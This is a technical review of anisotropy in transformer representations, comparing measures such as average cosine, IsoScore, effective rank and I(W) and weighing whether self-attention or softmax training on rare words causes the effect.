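# Is anisotropy inherent to self-attention, or a by-product of language modelling?

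## What anisotropy is and how it is measured

Anisotropy is the uneven spread of a set of vectors across directions. A set spread evenly across all directions is isotropic. In machine learning, the term usually describes the vectors inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many models of images and speech. A transformer represents each piece of its input as a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. In many trained transformers, these vectors are concentrated in a small part of the space, so the vectors for two unrelated words, such as "giraffe" and "mortgage", can point in nearly the same direction.

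Anisotropy matters to anyone who treats closeness between vectors as likeness in meaning, as document search does. It is also odd, because no term in the usual training objective directly rewards it. One explanation is that most words in a vocabulary are rare, and learning to predict such a vocabulary pushes vectors in a common direction. Another is that anisotropy comes from self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between words. A more recent explanation is that it comes from contingent choices in training, such as the optimizer. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) still consider the language-modelling and self-attention explanations plausible, and they warn that some conclusions in this literature depend on brittle metrics. Their warning is fair, and it is a good reason to discuss measurement before causes.

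### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix holds one row of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary item, and the model looks up the row for each token in the input. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the base version of Google's BERT both have 12 layers and hidden states of $d = 768$ numbers. GPT-2 is a decoder, which predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT is an encoder, which uses the whole sentence and learns by filling in blanks.

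Self-attention is the step in each layer that mixes information across tokens. From the current hidden state $x_i$ of the token at position $i$, the model computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i + b_K$ and a value $v_i$, where the matrices and biases are learned. It then scores every position $j$ that token $i$ may draw on and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

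$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key (64 in BERT, which runs several such attention "heads" in parallel). The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Two properties of the softmax recur in the later arguments. First, adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so only differences between scores affect the weights. Second, the weights concentrate on a few positions, making attention "sharp", only when those differences are fairly large. For example, a position whose score is 5 points higher than another's gets about 148 times as much weight.

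Layer normalisation keeps the size of hidden states under control. It subtracts from a vector $h$ the mean $\mu$ of its own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $g$ and a learned bias $b$, each with $d$ entries:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The bias $b$ is the same for every token. Whatever else it does, it adds one shared vector to every hidden state that passes through.

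The unembedding matrix $W$ comes after the last layer and, in most of the models discussed here, a final layer normalisation. It has one row $w_i$ per vocabulary item. The model takes the dot product of the last hidden state with each row, and another softmax turns these scores into a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Some models use weight tying, where one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding.

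### The observation that started the question

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, wanted to know how much a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. The obvious tool was cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" suggests that the model mostly ignores context only if random words have a much lower average cosine. If that average is 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than random words are on average, and context matters a great deal. The study therefore needed a baseline from random words, and the baseline itself was surprising.

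For each layer of GPT-2, BERT and the older recurrent model ELMo, Ethayarajh sampled a thousand word representations at random and averaged the cosines between them. The words came from sentences in five years of benchmark tasks on semantic similarity, and each word occurred in at least five different contexts. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 through layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's average also tended to rise with depth, though it was well above the last layer's value in the second-to-last layer. Nearly all the layers that use context had higher averages than the input layers, which do not use context.

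Ethayarajh took this as a sign that strong anisotropy is "inherent to" the way a model works context into its vectors, or at least a side effect of it. Much of the later literature is an attempt to choose between these two claims.

### What chance would give

An average cosine of 0.6 is striking only when compared with what we would expect from isotropic vectors. Random vectors often have sizeable cosines in two or three dimensions, but almost never in 768.

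To find the typical cosine between two random vectors, we can lay the first coordinate axis along one and scale the other to length 1. The cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine averages 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) calls $1/\sqrt{n}$, in $n$ dimensions, the "expected value" of the cosine, but this is the cosine's typical size; its expected value is 0. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distributions of the angles between random vectors, which support the folklore that such vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

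*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) compares the cosines between transformer representations with those between random isotropic vectors. The researchers drew pairs of vectors from isotropic Gaussian distributions of increasing dimension and plotted the 95th percentile of their cosine alongside the layer-averaged cosines of transformers for several kinds of input. The 95th percentile is about 0.06 at 768 dimensions, and the transformers' averages were clearly above the curve. If anything, the test is lenient towards isotropy, because it compares an average over many pairs with a threshold for a single pair. An average over thousands of pairs from a centred isotropic distribution would be much closer to 0.

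The baseline also changes with model size. A cosine of 0.1 is less than three standard deviations above zero in 768 dimensions, but nine in the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-65B. Godey and colleagues suggest that measures for large models should account for this. Most published comparisons between models of different widths do not, so small differences in average cosine between such models deserve little weight.

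### Five measures

Average cosine similarity is the most common measure. For $n$ vectors it is the mean cosine over all pairs. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, rewrote it so that they could compute it over hundreds of millions of sentences, and the rewriting is more informative than the original. With $\hat u_i$ for the vector $u_i$ scaled to length 1,

$$\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(u_i,u_j) \;=\; \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i \hat u_i \right\rVert^2 - n}{n^2 - n} \;\approx\; \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat u_i \right\rVert^2$$

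where the approximation holds for large $n$. So the average cosine is the squared length of the mean direction. It registers a common offset, a vector that all the hidden states share, and nothing about how the cloud spreads out around that offset. (It also cannot fall noticeably below 0 for a large set, whatever the shape.)

The remaining measures deal with spread, wholly or in part. Write $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$ for the variances of the cloud along its principal components, the perpendicular axes that principal component analysis finds by picking the direction of greatest variance, then the next greatest, and so on. The simplest summary is the share of the first component:

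$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) subtract the mean vector from the data and then use this share as their anisotropy score. A perfectly even cloud scores $1/d$ and a straight line scores 1. A score well above $1/d$ means the cloud has a dominant direction. Ethayarajh used a ratio of the same form as a second baseline, but the printed formula has no centring step. This matters because, without centring, the leading direction of a cloud far from the origin is roughly the direction from the origin to the cloud's mean.

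IsoScore looks at all the variances at once. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, start from the textbook definition, on which a distribution is isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, so that the variance is the same in every direction. Their procedure rotates the data onto its principal components, collects the variances in a vector $\lambda$, rescales that vector to $\hat\lambda = \sqrt{d}\,\lambda/\lVert\lambda\rVert$, and measures its distance from the vector of ones. This gives an "isotropy defect" $\delta$, which they convert into a score $\iota$ between 0 and 1:

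$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \hat\lambda - \mathbf{1} \rVert}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}}, \qquad \iota = \frac{\left(d - \delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\right)^2 - d}{d(d-1)}$$

The formula looks forbidding, but substituting the definitions into each other collapses it to something short:

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \iota = \frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

Here $k$ is roughly the number of dimensions over which the cloud spreads evenly. If half the directions have equal variance and the rest have none, IsoScore is about one half. Moving the whole cloud away from the origin does not change the score.

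Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed for signal processing, also counts dimensions. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix whose rows are the vectors. For centred data these are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Dividing each by their sum gives numbers $p_k$ that behave like probabilities, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

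$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_m \sigma_m}$$

This measure runs from 1, when only one direction is used, to $d$, when all are used equally. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) divides it by its largest possible value to get a fraction.

That leaves the partition-function score $I(W)$, which researchers apply mostly to embedding and unembedding matrices. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had worked out a theory of word embeddings in which the sum $Z(c) = \sum_i \exp(c \cdot w_i)$ is nearly the same for every direction $c$ of length 1. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) turned this into a measure by comparing the extremes:

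$$I(W) = \frac{\min_{\lVert c\rVert = 1} Z(c)}{\max_{\lVert c\rVert = 1} Z(c)}$$

An $I(W)$ of 1 means that no direction stands out. In the expansion of the exponential in $Z(c)$, the linear term is the sum of the $c \cdot w_i$, which depends on the vectors' common offset. The quadratic term depends on their spread around the origin. Either a common offset or an uneven spread can therefore make $I(W)$ low, and the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

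$I(W)$ is also hard to compute exactly, because it requires searching every direction. The standard approximation tries only the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$. When Rudman and colleagues rotated a test cloud by 120 degrees, which doesn't change its shape, the approximate score went from 0.45 to 0.67. A likely cause is that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, while $Z(c)$ and $Z(-c)$ differ whenever the vectors share an offset. $I(W)$ also depends on scale, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as agnostic to magnitude. Shrinking every row of $W$ a hundredfold brings all the exponentials, and therefore $I(W)$, close to 1 without changing the direction of any vector.

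### Two clouds on which the measures disagree

Two artificial clouds in 768 dimensions show how far apart these measures can be. Both consist of a very large number of Gaussian vectors.

The offset cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction, and every vector includes the same offset, which has a squared length of 768. The random part of each vector also has a squared length of about 768, so the total is about 1,536. The dot product of two different vectors averages about 768, because the terms involving the random parts average to zero. The average cosine is therefore close to $768/1536 = 0.5$, even though the cloud spreads equally in every direction around its own centre.

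The stretched cloud is centred at the origin, with a variance of 768 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 767. Its average cosine is 0 by symmetry. Individual cosines are often large, but the positive and negative ones cancel. The long axis accounts for 768 of the 1,535 units of variance, just over half.

| Measure | Offset cloud | Stretched cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0 |
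| First-component share, centred | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| First-component share, not centred | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.004 |
| Effective rank, centred | 768 | 708 |
| Effective rank, not centred | 708 | 708 |
| I(W) | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Average cosine rates the offset cloud as highly anisotropic and the stretched cloud as close to isotropic. IsoScore gives the opposite result and puts the stretched cloud at about 4 dimensions out of 768. The effective rank of the same cloud is 708, because effective rank is computed from singular values and IsoScore from variances. The long axis has 768 times the variance of any other axis but only about 28 times the singular value, which is 3.5 per cent of the sum of all the singular values. Without centring, the first-component share and the effective rank do not distinguish the two clouds.

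The measures also disagree on real models. Rudman and colleagues measured GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a compressed BERT on Wikipedia text, and every IsoScore was below 0.18, equivalent to even use of fewer than about 140 of 768 dimensions. They found no significant fall in IsoScore from the early layers to the late ones. Ethayarajh found that cosine similarities in GPT-2 rose sharply in the last few layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues used the first-component share and found a bell-shaped profile that peaked in the middle layers of every decoder they examined, including GPT-2, while encoders had a flatter profile. The most anisotropic layers of GPT-2 are therefore the last ones by cosine similarity, the middle ones by first-component share, and none in particular by IsoScore. The three groups also used different texts, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the worked clouds show that the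 measures can disagree even on the same data.

Sampling noise is another possible explanation for the differences between studies, though a weaker one. Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 pairs, where earlier studies had used as few as 1,000, and got much lower average cosines. They attributed this to sampling noise, which seems doubtful for any large gap. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the mean of a thousand independent ones has a standard error of about 0.03 at most. Differences in how the studies chose words are a more likely explanation.

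Rudman and colleagues conclude from this that average cosine and $I(W)$ do not measure isotropy at all, because isotropy is strictly a property of the covariance. That is reasonable as a definition, but the offset still matters to anyone who compares raw hidden states by cosine. Subtracting the mean vector, a common remedy, brings the average cosine close to 0 and leaves IsoScore unchanged. The distinction also matters for causes, because an explanation of why all the vectors drift the same way accounts for a common offset but may not account for a dominant direction.

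### Which vectors

Confusion also arises because papers on anisotropy have switched rather freely between measuring the rows of the unembedding matrix, the hidden states of the final layer and those of the middle layers. The unembedding matrix has one row for each vocabulary item, so a word that occurs once in a billion words counts as much as "the". A sample of hidden states from running text includes thousands for "the" and probably none for the rare word. During training, prediction errors change the unembedding matrix directly but affect a middle layer only through everything above it.

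Kulkarni and colleagues compared the unembedding matrices and final-layer hidden states of 108 small language models, which they had trained with varied settings (up to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings). The effective rank and average cosine of the unembedding matrices varied widely between models. Matrices with low effective rank had high cosines, but so did some with high effective rank. $I(W)$ stayed near 0.5 for most models, so it did little to distinguish them. The hidden states had higher effective rank, low average cosines and much less variation, and their geometry did not follow that of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that neither should be used as a proxy for the other. Anisotropy also differs between layers. In the larger models of the Pythia family, a set of open models released with their training checkpoints, Machina and Mercer found high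 average cosines in the middle layers and a sharp drop at the end of the stack. Describing such a model as isotropic or anisotropic therefore means little unless the layer is specified.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

The word "inherent" is as hard to interpret as the metrics. Some of the evidence concerns whether anisotropy is present before training. Godey and colleagues passed random inputs through a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial weights. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, regardless of how large an offset the inputs already had. Since the weights had not been trained on any data, this effect comes from the architecture, but training could in principle reverse or outweigh this small increase.

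A different claim is that training produces anisotropy because it helps the model achieve the sharp attention it needs. Sharp attention requires large differences between scores, and Godey and colleagues argue that these are easier to produce when queries and keys drift along a shared line. They concede that they have not shown sharp attention to be impossible without anisotropy. The natural test is to change the attention mechanism so that it can produce sharp attention in some other way, and then check whether the hidden states spread out.

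The strongest claim is that anisotropy is unavoidable in any trained transformer. A single clear counterexample would refute it. Machina and Mercer offer the larger Pythia models as one, although other measurements suggest that those models are anisotropic.

None of these claims entails the others. A tilt at initialisation might vanish in training, and a model might still work, though less well, without a useful distortion. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), Godey and colleagues argue mainly that anisotropy is useful to attention. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), Machina and Mercer argue that a trained transformer can avoid it. Both arguments could be right, although the papers' titles contradict each other.

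## The case that language modelling causes it: rare words and the softmax

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) gives the oldest detailed explanation of anisotropy, attributing it to how the softmax treats rare words rather than to attention. Gao and colleagues trained a standard translation transformer on English and German sentence pairs and looked at its word embeddings, which were also its unembedding rows because of weight tying. Nearly every pair of words had a positive cosine similarity, and in a two-dimensional projection the vocabulary sat in a narrow cone. In contrast, word vectors from Word2Vec, an older method that trains embeddings on their own, spread out around the origin, as did the output rows of a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

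The digits are a natural contrast, since there are only ten classes and all are about equally common. Word2Vec is a more awkward contrast because it learns from text with the same skewed word frequencies, so skew alone can't be the whole explanation. But the argument requires both skewed frequencies and a softmax over the full vocabulary, and Word2Vec is usually trained without that softmax.

### Pull and push

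For a hidden state $h$ and a correct next token $y$, the training loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -h \cdot w_y + \log \sum_l \exp(h \cdot w_l)$$

Training moves each parameter a small step against the gradient of this loss. For row $w_j$ of the unembedding matrix, the second term contributes $p_j h$, and the first contributes $-h$ if $j$ is the correct token and nothing otherwise. So

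$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \left(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]\right) h$$

With a learning rate $\eta$, one step adds $\eta(1-p_y)h$ to the correct token's row and subtracts $\eta\, p_j h$ from every other row. The correct token's row moves toward the hidden state $h$, and every other row moves away from $h$ in proportion to the probability the model gave its token. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) called this the "common enemy" effect in *Too Much in Common*. A frequent word is often the correct token, and those updates offset the pushes away from hidden states, but a rare word gets almost no such updates.

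Suppose a token never occurs in the training text, and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. With a learning rate of 0.1, the hidden state $(1,1)$ moves the token's row by $(-0.025, -0.025)$, and the hidden state $(1,-1)$ moves it by $(-0.025, +0.025)$. The total is $(-0.05, 0)$, because the updates add up in the first coordinate, which the two hidden states share, and cancel in the second.

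The drift has no limit, but it slows down because the token's probability falls along with its score. If the row starts at zero and nothing else in the model changes, the first coordinate reaches about −2 after a hundred such pairs, −4.2 after a thousand and −6.5 after ten thousand.

The same gradient gives "rare" a definite meaning at the start of training. An untrained model gives each of its $V$ vocabulary items a probability of about $1/V$. If all contexts still look much alike to the model, with a mean hidden state $\bar h$, then a word of frequency $f_j$ moves on average by

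$$\Delta w_j \approx \eta \left(f_j - \frac{1}{V}\right) \bar h$$

A word moves toward $\bar h$ if its frequency is above $1/V$ and away from $\bar h$ if its frequency is below that. Under Zipf's law, where a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, only about 4,400 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 have a frequency above $1/V$. The other 91 per cent all initially move in the same direction, away from $\bar h$. These rare words dominate the average cosine because it weights every word's embedding equally.

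The steps in this formula sum to zero over the vocabulary, as the exact gradients do. Plain gradient descent on an untied unembedding matrix therefore can't move the mean row. Any shift in the mean must have another source, such as the optimizer or weight tying, which a later section covers.

### The uniformly negative direction

Gao and colleagues turned the intuition into theorems, starting with a word that never appears. They hold every other parameter fixed and ask where the loss sends that word's row $w_N$. Only the softmax denominators contain $w_N$, so the problem reduces to

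$$\min_{w_N} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\left(\exp(h_i \cdot w_N) + C_i\right)$$

where $C_i$ collects the contributions of the other words. They call a vector $v$ a uniformly negative direction if $v \cdot h_i < 0$ for every hidden state $h_i$. If one exists, moving $w_N$ along it lowers every term at once. The loss approaches its lower bound only as the row's length goes to infinity. In the example above, $(-1, 0)$ is such a direction, and so is $(-1, 0.5)$. The uniformly negative directions always form a convex set, which is why unused words should end up in a cone together.

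Their second theorem shows that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, which is the set of all their weighted averages, does not contain the origin. If some weighted average of the hidden states is zero, then the same weighted average of the products $v \cdot h_i$ is also zero, so the products cannot all be negative. Adding a third hidden state, $(-1, 0)$, to the example rules out any direction $v$ that makes all the products negative.

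Gao and colleagues then argue that layer normalisation makes the condition hold almost automatically. Before the gain $g$ and bias $b$ come in, the coordinates of a normalised vector sum to zero. For every output $h'$, therefore,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{h'_k}{g_k} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{b_k}{g_k}$$

The right-hand side is the same for all tokens, and ordinary training does not hold it at zero. When it is nonzero, all the hidden states lie on a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin, and the vector $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$ or its negative is a uniformly negative direction.

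The proof is valid, but its result is weak because it holds even when the sheet barely misses the origin. Suppose every gain is 1 and every bias is 0.01. The sum is then not zero, so a uniformly negative direction exists. Yet the shared part of each hidden state is only a hundredth of the length of the rest, and it adds only 0.0001 to the average cosine. The important question is therefore how large the bias becomes, which is an empirical matter for a later section. The layer-normalisation argument also doesn't cover models such as Llama, whose final normalisation has no bias and does not subtract the mean.

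Real vocabulary items do appear now and then, so Gao and colleagues add a third theorem. They split the loss for a rare word into the part from sentences without the word and the part from the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of sentences that contain it. They assume that the first part is strongly convex with constant $\alpha$, meaning that it curves upward at least that much in every direction. The second part may curve downward, but by no more than $\beta$, and its size stays below $B$. If $\varepsilon < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, then the best row $w^*_\varepsilon$ for the rare word is close to the best row $w^*$ for a word that never appears:

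$$\lVert w^* - w^*_\varepsilon \rVert^2 \leq \frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Two rare words are both absent from nearly all the same sentences, so their best rows should be close to each other too.

The bound is correct, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the loss is strongly convex with constant $\alpha$. A strongly convex function has its minimum at a finite point, whereas the first theorem puts the minimum at infinity, so the two theorems can't describe the same loss. A penalty on large weights would make the loss strongly convex, but such penalties are usually small, which makes $\alpha$ small and the bound loose. With $\beta = B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the distance is about 0.06 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.67 for $\alpha = 0.01$. All three theorems also treat the rest of the model as fixed, including the hidden states that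 determine how the embeddings move, so they don't prove how all the parts change together.

### Do the pushes cancel?

Machina and Mercer object that training need not push rare words in a common direction. Training averages over batches of many hidden states, and if these point evenly in all directions, their pushes on a rare word roughly cancel, as the second coordinates did in the example. Machina and Mercer add that a model receives only small updates when it predicts confidently and correctly, and that most transformers train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step by its past gradients.

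The cancellation objection is correct when $\bar h = 0$, because the early update of every row is then zero on average, whatever the word frequencies. The account can therefore explain a shared direction among the rows only if the hidden states already have one.

There is a decent reply, however, and it makes the account stronger than the version with a single moving row. For two words $a$ and $b$, the softmax gives

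$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

If the hidden states average to zero, then so does this log-ratio, for every pair of words. On (geometric) average, the model would then give "the" the same probability as a word ten thousand times rarer. It could still make "the" more likely in most contexts, but only by making it far less likely than the rare word in others. A model that gets word frequencies right should have an average log-ratio of very roughly 9 for such a pair, which requires a nonzero mean hidden state. So skewed word frequencies favour a common offset in the hidden states.

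The offset can also grow from almost nothing. The gradient on the hidden state is $\sum_j p_j w_j - w_y$, and the final layer-normalisation bias $b$ is part of every last hidden state. Early in training, the average step on $b$ is therefore $\eta \sum_j (f_j - 1/V)\, w_j$, which moves $b$ toward the rows of frequent words. Those rows are also moving toward $\bar h$, which includes $b$. Each movement strengthens the other, and both vanish if all words are equally frequent.

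But the loop also stops once the model's average prediction for each word matches the word's frequency, because the average push on $b$ is then zero. An offset that only has to encode word frequencies can also be short compared with the hidden states. A model can even do without the offset by learning a separate constant for each word's score. BERT has such constants, and Ethayarajh still found high average cosines in it. The reply therefore answers the objection that there is no shared direction, but it doesn't explain why an offset would grow large enough to give cosines of 0.6 or more.

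Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean row from every row of an embedding matrix nearly restores isotropy, as measured by $I(W)$. Machina and Mercer repeated the test on the Pythia models and got almost perfect scores for all those with at least 410 million parameters. But centring made little difference to the unembedding matrix of Falcon-7B, another open language model. For most of these matrices, then, the anisotropy is a common offset, which is what a shared push should produce. That account explains less when a dominant direction remains after centring.

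### Experiments on rare words

Changing only how rare words train is a better test than any of these arguments. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) did this in several ways in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. They trained a six-layer decoder on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30 per cent of the items), medium (50 per cent) and rare (20 per cent) groups. In the first steps of training, the rare embeddings left the cloud of embeddings first and the others followed.

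They then froze the rare embeddings at their random starting values, so that group's $I(W)$ stayed high. The frequent group trained as usual, yet its $I(W)$ rose from 0.426 to 0.840. When they froze the rare embeddings only up to a chosen step, the rare group's $I(W)$ fell steeply once its training began. The frequent group's $I(W)$ then fell too, and the cosine similarity between the two groups rose.

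To find out which part of the gradient was responsible, Yu and colleagues split the gradient on a rare row into three: (a) the pull from contexts where the word is correct, (b) the push from contexts where the correct word is not rare, and (c) the push from contexts where the correct word is rare. Blocking (c) alone changed little. With (b) active, $I(W)$ was lower, and the perplexity on rare words was almost ten times what it was with (b) blocked. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

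Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, reduces the push on a rare word's row according to how seldom the word has recently occurred. A second gate applies to the very rarest words. They tested the method on a 24-layer model with the GPT-2 medium architecture, trained from scratch.

| Model and training | I(W), all rows | Perplexity, all words | Perplexity, frequent words | Perplexity, rare words |
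|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, normal | 0.293 | 20.77 | 16.58 | 814 |
| 6 layers, rare rows frozen | 0.739 | 20.78 | 16.48 | 3,018 |
| 6 layers, push (c) blocked | 0.317 | 20.76 | 16.61 | 645 |
| 24 layers, normal | 0.377 | 15.51 | 13.30 | 439 |
| 24 layers, with gating | 0.813 | 15.51 | 13.35 | 75 |

$I(W)$ dropped back to 0.367 without the first gate, which handles push (b), and was 0.701 without the second. This is good causal evidence that pushes on rare words distort the embedding matrix, and it is the best evidence for this account.

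$I(W)$ depends on scale, and a row that gets fewer pushes may well stay short, so it is hard to tell from $I(W)$ how much gating changed the rows' directions. The word-similarity tests use only cosines, and on MEN, a set of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.55 under gating, so the directions clearly did change. A bigger limitation for the question of anisotropy in transformers generally is that Yu and colleagues measured only embedding matrices and did not report on the hidden states in between.

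Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) changed the pull instead. Their method, syntactic smoothing, spreads part of each prediction's target over words with similar grammatical roles. The gradient on row $j$ becomes $(p_j - q_j)h$, where $q_j$ is word $j$'s share of the target, so a rare noun gets some pull whenever a more common noun occurs. They reported less anisotropy and better performance on infrequent words. The result agrees with the gating experiments, but softer targets also change how confident the model becomes, and the method doesn't isolate frequency as cleanly.

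Gao and colleagues had tried a less targeted remedy, a penalty on the average cosine between word embeddings. It spread the embeddings out and raised the base transformer's English–German translation score from 27.30 to 28.38 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The improvement is evidence that the cone does some harm, but it reveals little about the cause, because the penalty would work against a cone of any origin. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, that embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite the penalty.

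### Frequent words that stay put

Bernas and colleagues also start from word frequency, but focus on frequent tokens. For each token, they computed the centroid of its input embeddings across training checkpoints after warm-up, then measured the embeddings' average distance from it. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, frequent tokens stayed closer to their centroids, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log-frequency. In two EuroBERT encoders, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues call EuroBERT a weaker instance of the same pattern, and suggest that its fill-in-the-blank training and balanced mix of languages weaken the effect. But a correlation of 0.1 has the opposite sign, and for the larger EuroBERT model they have to rely on the minimum and maximum distances instead.

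Bernas and colleagues treat a token's positions at successive checkpoints as random draws around a settled point, so they interpret a rare token's larger mean distance from its centroid as greater noise. But a rare token that drifted steadily in one direction would also be far from its centroid on average. The mean distance doesn't show which is happening, and steady drift would be closer to the common-enemy explanation.

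They use this concentration to make an argument about gradients. They assume that, locally, embeddings lie near a smooth curved surface and cluster around a centre. A point at a small distance $t$ from the centre is then displaced by about $t$ along the surface but only about $t^2$ out of it, much as a small patch of the Earth looks flat. The gradient on a linear layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and the error signal from above, so updates should fall mainly along the surface, and the ratio of their off-surface part to their along-surface part should shrink in proportion to $t$. The layers then respond more to the directions the inputs already occupy, which strengthens those directions in turn.

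The feedback that Bernas and colleagues describe is plausible but unproven. They assume both the surface and the clustering, and they say their analysis is local and best suited to early training. They also derive an upper limit for each of the two parts and divide one limit by the other, but this doesn't bound the ratio itself, because the part along the surface could be far below its limit.

Their experiments cover ten models. For each layer and a set of chosen tokens, they used principal component analysis to find the main directions of early activations, then compared the gradient's energy in those directions with its energy in an equal number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the main directions often had at least ten times as much energy. This ratio usually fell later in training. At the input to the last layer of the larger EuroBERT model, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

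The early result is less surprising than it looks, because the gradient matrix being tested is a sum of products of activations and error signals. Even if the error signals were pure noise, most of the matrix's energy would lie along the directions in which the activations vary most, which are the directions that principal component analysis picks. The experiment confirms that gradients follow concentration already present in the activations, but not that word frequency created it. A network trained on images could show the same pattern if its activations were clustered.

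### From the output matrix to the middle layers

Most of the evidence so far concerns embedding matrices, but much of the debate about transformers concerns hidden states. The effect could spread from one to the other in a few ways. With weight tying, a shared offset in the unembedding rows is also a shared offset in the input vectors. It can then persist through the layers because residual connections add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. These connections also carry gradients back from the output, so any layer could learn to add part of the offset that helps with word frequencies. Bernas and colleagues propose a third way, in which the feedback along favoured directions repeats from layer to layer.

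None of these has to involve the middle layers much. The bias in the final layer normalisation can provide the whole offset by itself. If the pressure comes from the output, anisotropy should be strongest there and weaker in earlier layers. Measured by average cosine, GPT-2 fits this pattern but the larger Pythia models do not. The mismatch that Kulkarni and colleagues found between unembedding matrices and final hidden states is also a difficulty for the account, since the two are multiplied together in the same dot product. The account is therefore strong for the output matrix but speculative for most of the rest of the network.

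### What should follow if the account is right

If rare symbols cause anisotropy, models without them should be only weakly anisotropic. In the early-training formula, the push on each row depends on the gap between its symbol's frequency and $1/V$, so it disappears when all symbols are equally common. Character frequencies vary too, but a character vocabulary lacks the long tail of rare symbols found in a word vocabulary. Speech and image models that never predict from a skewed vocabulary should be even less likely to develop a common offset.

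The derivation does not depend on how the model computed $h$, so attention should make no difference, and a recurrent network with the same vocabulary and softmax should be as anisotropic as a transformer. Gao and colleagues reported similar embeddings in a translation model built on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Their cosine penalty also improved an LSTM language model's test perplexity on WikiText-2, a smaller Wikipedia collection, from 65.8 to 64.1. Both results again concern embeddings, not hidden states.

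Anisotropy should also grow during training. Machina and Mercer take earlier work to imply a steady increase, but did not find one. They followed $I(W)$ for the unembedding matrices of three Pythia models over 21 checkpoints. In the models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, it fell sharply from its value at random initialisation and then gradually recovered. About a third of the way through training, the smaller model's score began to fall again, and it continued until the matrix was almost completely anisotropic. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's score declined slowly and settled at around 0.77.

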